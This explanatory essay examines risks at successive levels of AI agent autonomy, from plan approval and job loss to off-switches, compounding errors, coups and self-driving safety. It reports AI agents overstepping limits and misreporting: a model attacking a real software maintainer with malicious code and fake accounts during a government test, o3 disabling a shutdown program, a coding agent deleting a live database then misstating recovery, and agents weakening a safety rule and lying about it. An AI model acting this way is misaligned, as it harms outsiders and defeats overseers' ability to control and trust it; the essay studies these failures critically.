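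A plan that said only "fix the duplicate payments" would have hidden the flaw too. Agents can also depart from their plans, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as an accurate account of what the agent will do. Approving a plan at the start therefore can't replace every later check. People can't approve every step of a long task, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that they make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is.

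For the checkout, the developer might approve the plan, let the agent read logs and run tests in a sandbox (a sealed-off workspace) without asking, and require a second approval before the first refund. With three requests a day instead of 200, she has time to read them all. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The protection then depends on someone setting up the sandbox correctly, but they have to do that only once, and they can do it when they aren't in the middle of another task.

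Checking an agent's work along the way can also save time, because catching an error early leaves less work to redo. In a 48-person experiment reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirming the work at intermediate points took 13.5% less time than confirming it only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

None of these experiments measures whether approving plans prevents more harm than approving single actions. Researchers could test this fairly easily by planting the same serious error in the plan for half the participants and in a single action request for the others, then counting how many people in each group catch it. Until someone does, the case for focusing human attention on plans and irreversible actions is an inference from how people behave, though a reasonable one.

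### Who loses work?

Morris and colleagues list three social risks at Level 4: mass job displacement, society-wide ennui (a loss of purpose) and a decline in human exceptionalism. They link job displacement to Expert AGI, a capability level at which AI could replace people in more and more industries. As with rapid societal change, this risk depends more on the AI's capability than on its role, but Level 4 does let one person run several jobs at once, because working with the AI no longer takes their full attention.

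Whether higher output per person leads to fewer jobs depends on demand for what people produce, which no test of an AI system can measure. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, developers who use the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests, which are packages of proposed code changes. The keenest developers may have adopted the check first, and more pull requests aren't necessarily more useful software. But if the gain is real, a company that wants the same amount of software as before needs 20% fewer developers. If cheaper software leads the company to order 25% more, it needs as many developers as it has now.

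Two studies of actual employment reached different results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analysed American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours.

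The two results are compatible. An average over all workers can hide losses among the youngest, and a company that stops hiring beginners may leave its existing staff's pay and hours unchanged. The American study can't prove that AI caused the fall, because other changes, such as a slump in technology hiring, might have hit young workers in those occupations hardest. Both studies cover a period when most people at work used AI as a tool or consultant, so they provide little evidence about workplaces where agents lead. They also predate the much stronger systems of 2026. The American finding about automation still suggests that how employers use AI matters as well as how capable it is.

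Employment figures also can't show why people leave a profession. Some may fear that employers will hire fewer of them, while others may no longer find purpose in the work if a machine can do it better. More jobs would help only the first group.

### Purpose and human exceptionalism

People whose work shifts to reviewing what AI produces can lose the part of their job they enjoyed. One developer in the survey by Wu and colleagues described "the psychological shift from actively writing code to mostly reviewing and editing code", and said it changed how tiredness feels over a long week. Respondents who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks also tended to agree more that agents had reduced their satisfaction with work. The correlation was modest (0.34) and doesn't show which causes which, since people who dislike the new work may find it more tiring.

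The same survey gives little support to the idea of widespread ennui, at least among programmers who use agents. Of those surveyed, 72% said agents had made coding more enjoyable, and 83% said agents had reduced their workload. About half said they sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. But the sample didn't include people who hated working with agents or had already left the profession.

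Responsibility without control may damage a job more than having less to do. Bank staff interviewed by Lee and colleagues had to tell customers about loan decisions made by an automated system. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it", one said, and several complained that they couldn't see the system's reasons or correct it when it missed something important. An approver has more power than they did, because an approver can reject a decision. But an approver who can't follow what the agent is doing similarly has to answer for a decision they didn't really make. In another workplace, where software now assigned the tasks, a worker missed the contact with managers and colleagues that came from planning the day's work together.

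These accounts come from a few of 16 interviews, and most of the systems involved were older and simpler than today's agents. The accounts suggest that any loss of purpose may come from how employers arrange the work around an AI. For example, a bank could let its staff reopen a decision without making the system less capable.

The decline of human exceptionalism is the vaguest of the three risks. It presumably means that people stop believing humans are special because of what they can do. This would depend mainly on AI's capability, since an AI that only answered questions could shake that belief just as badly if it outperformed every mathematician. The decline also isn't obviously harmful. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still play chess, study it and admire strong players. But chess is an easier case than mathematics, because most chess players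 never relied on the game for a living or expected to add to human knowledge by playing it, while young mathematicians hope to do both in their work.

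## What changes when AI acts without a person's involvement?

At Level 5, the system never waits for a person before acting. The person can set the goal beforehand, read the logs and stop the system, but can't redirect it while it works, like the observer in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

The wording of the goal therefore matters more than at lower levels. If the shop's developer tells a Level 4 agent to stop customers from being charged twice, it may ask her whether two identical purchases on one day count as a mistake. A Level 5 agent decides that itself unless she thought of the question the evening before, and she won't think of every such question in advance.

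Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of agents that act without a person's involvement outweigh the benefits in most cases, and some researchers say that nobody should build them. But Feng and colleagues see a case for these agents when the material is so complex that a person's input would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a sealed environment and its mistakes can't affect anything outside it.

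### What makes a log useful

A good log lets someone find out what happened and reverse it. If an entry reads only "refund issued", the developer still needs the customer, the amount, the time, the reason and the state of the account before the refund. She also needs a record of what changed in the shop's systems that doesn't depend on the agent's description and that the agent can't edit.

An agent's own description of its situation can mislead an automated monitor as well as a person. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which the company supplies only to approved organisations. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated,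 despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic later tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, but it missed this incident because the reasoning misled it. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

Somebody also has to find the important entries. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth in August, seven months after the incident happened, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan marked 9.2 million of them for closer review. Reading those at one a minute would take a person roughly 80 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them.

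At this scale, people mostly read what another AI selects for them. They can still do this well if the selection is good and arrives in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on live data from systems in use, with staged releases and a procedure for handling incidents. A log read only after something breaks is still useful to investigators, but it doesn't protect anyone while the failure is happening.

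### Why an off-switch is hard to use well

An off-switch prevents only the harm that hasn't happened yet. If the payment agent starts sending wrong refunds at midnight, one every ten seconds, it will have sent 2,880 by the time the developer arrives at eight in the morning, and stopping it then won't bring the money back. Stopping it halfway through a job can also lead to double refunds, as a careless handover can at Level 3.

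She also has to decide when to stop the agent. Suppose switching it off closes the checkout and costs £2,000 in lost sales. Letting a real fault run until it is obvious costs £50,000. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 4% (2,000 ÷ 50,000). But if she stops the agent every time she thinks the chance has reached 4%, 24 of every 25 stops will be false alarms. Few managers would tolerate that for long, and an employee who has closed the checkout for five false alarms will probably hesitate the sixth time, even though she was right to stop the agent each time.

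Stopping an agent tends to become more disruptive as an organisation relies on it more. A shop can switch the agent off for a day if it still has people who know how to run the checkout by hand, but it has no fallback if it has let those people go or let their skills fade. Designers can reduce the disruption by offering switches that limit the agent without shutting it off. The developer might freeze refunds while leaving the checkout open, or make the agent ask for approval again. Feng and colleagues leave open how to design the switch and the monitoring that would show a person when to use it.

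An agent may also interfere with attempts to shut it down. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes disabled a shutdown program to finish a set of maths problems. The off-switch therefore has to be where the agent can't access it. It also has to stop whatever the agent has started elsewhere, including other agents.

### How errors compound

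A long job gives an agent many chances to fail. If each of the *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure spoils the job, the job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that seems nearly perfect over ten steps can therefore fail most hundred-step jobs. The table also shows that cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent work about ten times as long at the same overall success rate, so small improvements in reliability can greatly extend how long an agent can usefully run alone.

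Real agents can do better or worse than this model implies. They can do better by noticing a mistake, for instance when a test fails, and repairing it. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of its errors in time has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. This works for code in a sandbox, where a failed test does no harm, but not for a payment to the wrong person, because the money has left by the time the agent notices.

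An agent's mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that language models became more likely to err when their context contained their earlier errors, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. A misunderstanding at the start can be worse than either kind of mistake. An agent might misread its goal in one run out of 100 and then get every step of that run wrong. Its error rate per step would still be 1%, and 99% of its runs would be flawless, compared with 37% in the table. But the bad run would contain 100 wrong actions, all consistent with one another, so the agent's own checks may well miss them.

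The simple formula, which assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person, may still be a fair guide to averages. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that it fitted test results for agents up to early 2025 reasonably well. Today's agents can manage much longer tasks, and an owner can't tell from an average whether next week's failure will be one wrong refund or 3,000.

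A person who checks an agent's work at step 20 can stop a series of related errors, since they probably don't share the agent's misunderstanding. At Level 5 no person checks the work, and a second agent used as a checker may misread the goal in the same way if it is built on the same model.

### When the aim itself is wrong

An agent can also do every step correctly and still do harm if its goal isn't what people wanted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) as a model reliably acting as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". A model can therefore be misaligned in its goal or in what it would do to reach an acceptable goal.

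Developers can't specify everything they want from a model, so they train it partly by rewarding results they can measure. The model may learn to produce those results in ways they didn't intend. For example, a payment agent that has learned to reduce complaints might make the complaints form harder to find. At Level 2, the developer would reject this suggestion, but at Level 5 the agent could remove the form without anyone's approval, and the drop in complaints would look like an improvement.

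A model is equally misaligned whether it suggests a harmful idea to a person or acts on the idea itself. When it acts autonomously, no person is there to turn the idea down, and its agency gives it the means to carry the idea out. Anthropic observes in its work on covert sabotage that an agent with broad permission to edit code, run experiments and write to researchers may also be able to interfere with that work.

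More capable agents make fewer ordinary errors, but they can be more dangerous when their aim is wrong. For example, an agent whose aim is to hide a complaints form is more likely to succeed if it can find the right file and try another method when the first fails. Having the agent check its own work won't help much, because hiding the form counts as success under that aim.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

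In July 2026, a model that UK AISI was testing went well beyond its task and acted against real people. The test measured how well seven models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a security challenge. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and actions, and had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms both points. The safeguards were also off in Anthropic's four other incidents, but there the internet access was a mistake.

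Nobody supervised the UK AISI cybertesting runs as they happened. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

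The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute's general security monitoring then detected unusual traffic leaving one of its machines. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but this was up to three days after the first action, and the institute concedes that monitoring built for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner. An approval step in somebody else's project prevented the worst outcome. The maintainer was an expert reviewing code for software they cared about, and did much better than most of the paid testers who faced a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment on approval.

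The setup explains part of the behaviour. The agent was doing a hacking exercise, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately. It also had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. But it went beyond the test even in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

The model may have thought that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at the institute by replaying the run with simulated tools that had no access to the real internet. Long-running agents work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

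With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with 16 pieces of evidence added, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as motivated reasoning. The model gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and every clearly invalid reason they found favoured carrying on. They suspect that training had put too much reward on finishing tasks, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence indirect. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13%.

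The institute also built 100 simulated challenges to find out whether other models would do something similar.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
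| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at 0% may not be equally safe. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might go ahead. The low figures for the newer Claude models are hard to interpret because those models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, though Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure may instead overstate the danger, since the model stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated and may have thought that nobody could get hurt.

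All these results come from hacking exercises with the safeguards off, so we can't infer from them how often an agent doing someone's accounts would behave like this. The institute found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic believes that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In its four other incidents, the company found no goals beyond the assigned exercises. The institute likewise concluded that the agent acted as it did to complete its task. Acting this way to complete a task is a milder form of misalignment than pursuing a hidden ambition, but the harm to the maintainer would have been the same if the code had been added.

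### A deleted database

Ordinary use also produces accidents, though they are usually less dramatic. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried and was able to restore it.

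Lemkin had been talking to the agent for days, but the agent didn't need his approval to run a command on the database, so for that one action he was out of the loop and found out afterwards. His instruction was only text for the model to take into account and didn't prevent anything. The agent's report on the damage was also wrong, which is why an independent record and a working backup are valuable. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. This change reduces the agent's agency and works whether or not the model follows instructions.

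### Fewer people who can refuse

The other risk Morris and colleagues list at Level 5 is concentration of power, which may come from an agent that does exactly what its owner wants. Rulers and executives have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but units they were counting on wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

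The formula for compounding errors also applies to bad orders. If an illegal order has to pass through 100 officials, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If agents do the work and five people approve it, the chance falls to about 5%. If the agents need no approval, the chance depends entirely on whether they would refuse. In practice, officials don't decide independently. One refusal often encourages others, which probably makes a large staff a better safeguard than this calculation suggests, though fear can keep everyone quiet.

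Autonomy therefore matters more here than it does for job losses. An AI consultant can help officials work faster, but they still have to decide to act on its advice. The need to persuade them goes away only if the system can act without them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes three routes to a seizure of power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government or army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattack. They recommend that AI developers train systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities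 among several institutions.

The main objection is that such a coup would require many things to go wrong in public. An army would need years to replace its soldiers with robots, and parliament, the courts and rival agencies would see it happening and probably have capable AI of their own. Rules on autonomous weapons might also slow it down. This is a good reason to doubt that a coup would be easy, but it partly assumes that safeguards are already in place. Rivals will have comparable AI only if no single group gets far ahead, and a parliament can object to a robot army's chain of command only if it knows what the robots have been trained to obey. The objection is weakest against hidden loyalties in AI systems, because nobody would see them until the systems acted on them.

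*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over economies and governments without anyone planning it. In the paper's account, these institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Each employer and ministry may have sensible reasons to rely more on AI, but as AI takes over these functions, people gradually lose their bargaining power. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to worry about a general strike. Companies could then use their wealth to influence the state, and the state could make it harder for people to organise against either.

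Critics object that people would still own property and have votes, and that AI systems aligned with them could warn them and help them resist. Pensioners, for example, keep a great deal of political influence without working. The reply is that pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, and that good advice doesn't remove competitive pressure. A company whose AI warns it against replacing its staff may replace them anyway if its rivals are doing so.

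Historical comparisons are only loose. Some governments that live off oil have paid little attention to their citizens, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions may be more likely to survive oil money if they are strong before it arrives. There is no direct evidence yet for either the argument about coups or the one about gradual decline. Both rest on a mechanism that is easy to understand but hard to test before it is too late to do much about it.

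### Who answers for agents that direct other agents?

Courts can assign responsibility when only one company and one chatbot are involved. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

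Responsibility is harder to assign when a task passes through a longer chain of agents. For example, the shop's agent might ask a payment company's agent to correct the double charges, and that agent might pass the job to a bank's agent, which takes money from the wrong accounts. The developer told her agent to fix a fault. The payment company can point out that the request it received was badly worded, and the bank can point out that it did what the request asked. The companies that trained the models saw none of this. Each party may have acted reasonably by its own standards.

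Instructions can also change when one agent passes them to another. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an ordinary engineering job in which an agent passed a firm safety requirement to a second agent in a weaker form. Both agents took the weaker form as permission to drop the requirement, although the user hadn't asked them to. When the user checked, the first agent gave a false answer about what it had done.

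Sometimes no chain of instructions connects the agents. In the UK AISI test, one agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. No person or agent had put the first agent in charge of the others.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we can't fairly blame operators for what a learning machine does if they could neither predict nor control it. But people can still be at fault for an earlier decision, such as giving an agent access to a bank's accounts with no spending limit. A law could also make whoever deploys an agent pay for the damage it does, whether or not they were careless, as many countries' laws already do for defective products. The victim would then be compensated without having to reconstruct a conversation between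 three machines.

Such a rule must still specify who is responsible. For the July test, it could be the institute, which removed the safeguards and opened the internet connection, or Anthropic, which trained the model. The Record reports that this and similar incidents raised questions about liability across the industry. Naming a responsible person before each deployment, as Ghanem proposes for software security, at least avoids a search for one afterwards. This is fair only if that person can limit what the agents may do and can find out what they did. Otherwise, the person is in the same position as the bank staff who had to explain loan decisions they hadn't made.

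## Does every step up in autonomy add risk?

Researchers disagree about whether risk rises steadily with autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues think it does, and conclude that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents. Many human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, worry most about the middle of the scale, where a person has to supervise a machine that rarely fails. Others argue that a person who approves nearly everything offers so little protection that replacing the approval step with a better safeguard can lower risk.

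### Risk by type of harm

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about AI agents from product pages, industry surveys, news reports and research. They sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values, such as privacy and safety, and considered how these would change as a model gained more control of its own program. They conclude that the risk grows for nine of the values, and expect a mixture of new risks and new benefits for the other five.

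| Type of harm | What they expect as the model gains control |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Grows: a wrong choice of tool becomes a chain of errors |
| Loss of privacy | Grows: the agent can connect and reveal data from calendars, messages and contacts |
| Security breaches | Grows: an attacker who hijacks the agent gains access to everything connected to it |
| Physical and other safety harms | Grows: actions that are harmless individually can combine into a harmful result |
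| False information | Grows: the agent can tailor it to each person and post it on several platforms |
| Job loss | Mixed: the agent replaces some workers but helps others do more |
| Wasted time | Mixed: accurate agents save time, but people struggle to trace the errors of inaccurate ones |
| Unfair treatment | Mixed: most of the risk comes from the underlying model and is present at every level |

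Mitchell and colleagues object to the top level mainly on grounds of safety and security. At the lower levels, developers decide which code can run, so they can, for example, prevent an agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code might find a way around such a limit. The objection is to agents that can write and run new code beyond constraints set in advance, so it may not apply to a coding agent in a well-sealed sandbox.

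These conclusions come from reasoning about each value, not from measuring harm at different levels of autonomy. Several of the risks depend on agency more than autonomy. For example, whether an agent can drain a bank account depends on whether it has access to the account, not on how closely anyone watches it.

The argument also assumes that people use the control they keep. Mitchell and colleagues give an example from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before staff compared warning systems and found the mistake. Human judgment worked very well there, but someone approving an agent's fiftieth routine request of the day doesn't have the independent evidence those staff could consult, or an alarm that nobody could ignore.

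### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains why people make poor supervisors of reliable machines. Designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

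Taking over is hard partly because skills fade without practice. An operator who has only watched the controls for months may handle them clumsily, yet people usually have to take over when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm immediately doesn't have that time.

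Monitoring an automated system is also hard. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't keep close visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without thinking about them. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

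Better automation can make these problems worse, because operators get less practice at handling failures when failures are rare. A system that fails once every five years gives its operator almost none. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training. The shop's developer would face this problem if an agent ran the checkout perfectly for two years and then failed on the busiest day of the year.

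Bainbridge argues that a fault that can become serious within seconds needs a reliable automatic response rather than a human fallback, whatever the expense. If engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the plant. This advice is compatible with automating a weak human check, but also with Mitchell and colleagues' view that some systems are too dangerous to build.

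### Do people cope worse when better automation fails?

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage, or if it took over a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. They used a rank correlation, from −1 to +1, to measure how each outcome changed with the degree of automation.

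| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance when it failed and a person took over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 | 12 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |

With more automation, people performed better while it worked and tended to report less workload, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also less aware of what was happening and performed worse when it failed. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder.

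The pattern was stronger in experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90 in those experiments, though this figure comes from very few of them. People who choose actions themselves may stay familiar enough with a situation to take over. On Morris's scale, a similar change happens between Level 2, where the person decides what to do with the AI's advice, and Level 4, where the AI decides and the person approves.

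In the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, performance after a failure tended to fall as automation increased. They found no safe medium level, but their results don't show that the middle of the scale is the most dangerous part. The failure tests all required a person to take over, so they don't cover systems that handle their own failures. Rank correlations also don't show how large the effects are, so a large gain in routine use might outweigh a small loss in a rare failure.

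It is also unclear whether the trade-off exists outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and those four show little sign of the trade-off. More automation clearly helped airline pilots in one, made routine performance worse for military personnel in another, and had no effect on any measure for air traffic controllers.

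They then tested the idea with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports that the crews' awareness rose with more automation, and that the predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck, but the software that helped the crews with their procedures kept working. A better assistant could help people deal with a stuck valve and still leave them worse off when the assistant itself breaks down. The awareness test covered which readings were important, but not their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt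 more out of the loop with more automation.

The point about the valve is convincing, so the simulator study doesn't refute the lumberjack effect. But the point doesn't make the original evidence any more relevant to experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. Most people who supervise AI agents today have more experience than a student in an experiment but much less specific training than a nuclear crew.

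### Attention in partly automated cars

Driving is a good test case because cars with different levels of automation share the same roads. At SAE Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared Level 2 with ordinary driving. Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by about half a standard deviation.

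However, their overall mental workload was about the same, so supervising the car wasn't restful. Drivers in simulators also did more unrelated tasks, such as using a phone, but on real roads the increase was small and not statistically significant. Drivers may be more careful when a crash could hurt them, which is one reason not to rely too heavily on simulators.

How people use their spare attention seems to matter most. Automation lets drivers watch the road more closely but gives them less reason to do so. An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), found that drivers completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car screen when automation handled both steering and speed. They were less aware of the road if they were busy with something else, but could be more aware than in ordinary driving if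 someone had asked them to look out for objects.

At SAE Level 3 the driver can stop watching the road but must take over when the car alerts them. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers about 310 metres in ten seconds, and in that time a driver who was reading has to look up, work out what is wrong and act. Drivers face the problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants, but with much less time to respond. An earlier alert makes taking over easier, but the car can give one only if it detects early enough that it cannot handle the situation.

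Two well-known crashes show that a person can fail as a safeguard and that having no driver can also be dangerous. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at a phone. In 2023 a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. A human driver would probably have realised that someone was under the car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions both as crashes that damaged public confidence and led companies to close their programmes.

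### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's taxis operate at SAE Level 4, so nobody in the car has to supervise or take over. If every step up in autonomy added risk, they should be the most dangerous cars on the road. Waymo has published a comparison with human drivers, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has published an independent one. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises the independent study, by Teoh and colleagues.

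| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes causing any injury | 82% fewer than human drivers | 81% fewer |
| Another measure | 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to police |

Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The company took the human figure from police records for the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 74%.

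Teoh and colleagues handled unreported crashes differently. They read the companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to police, which were 22% of the 736 they assessed. This required judgment, but the results were similar, so Waymo's methods are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The reduction also varied between cities. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively few miles, IIHS found that its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

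Other differences make the comparison less even. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted, and that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Neither analysis covers freeways. Still, it's hard to explain such a large difference only by empty cars and lower speed limits.

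The figures show that a highly autonomous system can be safer than a person doing the same job, but not that Waymo's cars are safer without a supervisor than with one. Testing that would require crash rates for the same cars with a safety driver on board. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report, 25 happened under supervision, but Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so we can't calculate the supervised crash rate. Even with the mileage, the comparison might be unfair, because companies tend to use supervised cars to test newer software on less familiar roads.

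### Why driving may be a special case

Driving is narrow compared with the work people give to general AI agents. A self-driving taxi has to reach an address without hitting anything, and it can do little besides steer, accelerate and brake. An office agent might draft contracts and also delete old customer records, and success at the first task is little evidence that it will do the second well.

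Safety is also easier to measure in driving than in office work. Crashes are usually obvious, companies must report them, and police records provide a crash rate for human drivers to compare against. If an agent gives a customer's details to the wrong supplier, nobody may notice for a year. Office work also has no unit like the mile for calculating an error rate, since one action might open a document and the next might transfer a company's savings.

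Waymo had years to improve its system before removing the driver. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. AI companies, by contrast, release new models every few months, and a safety record built with one model may not apply to its replacement. People also try to trick general agents through emails and web pages, and some agents may look for unintended ways to complete a task, as Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

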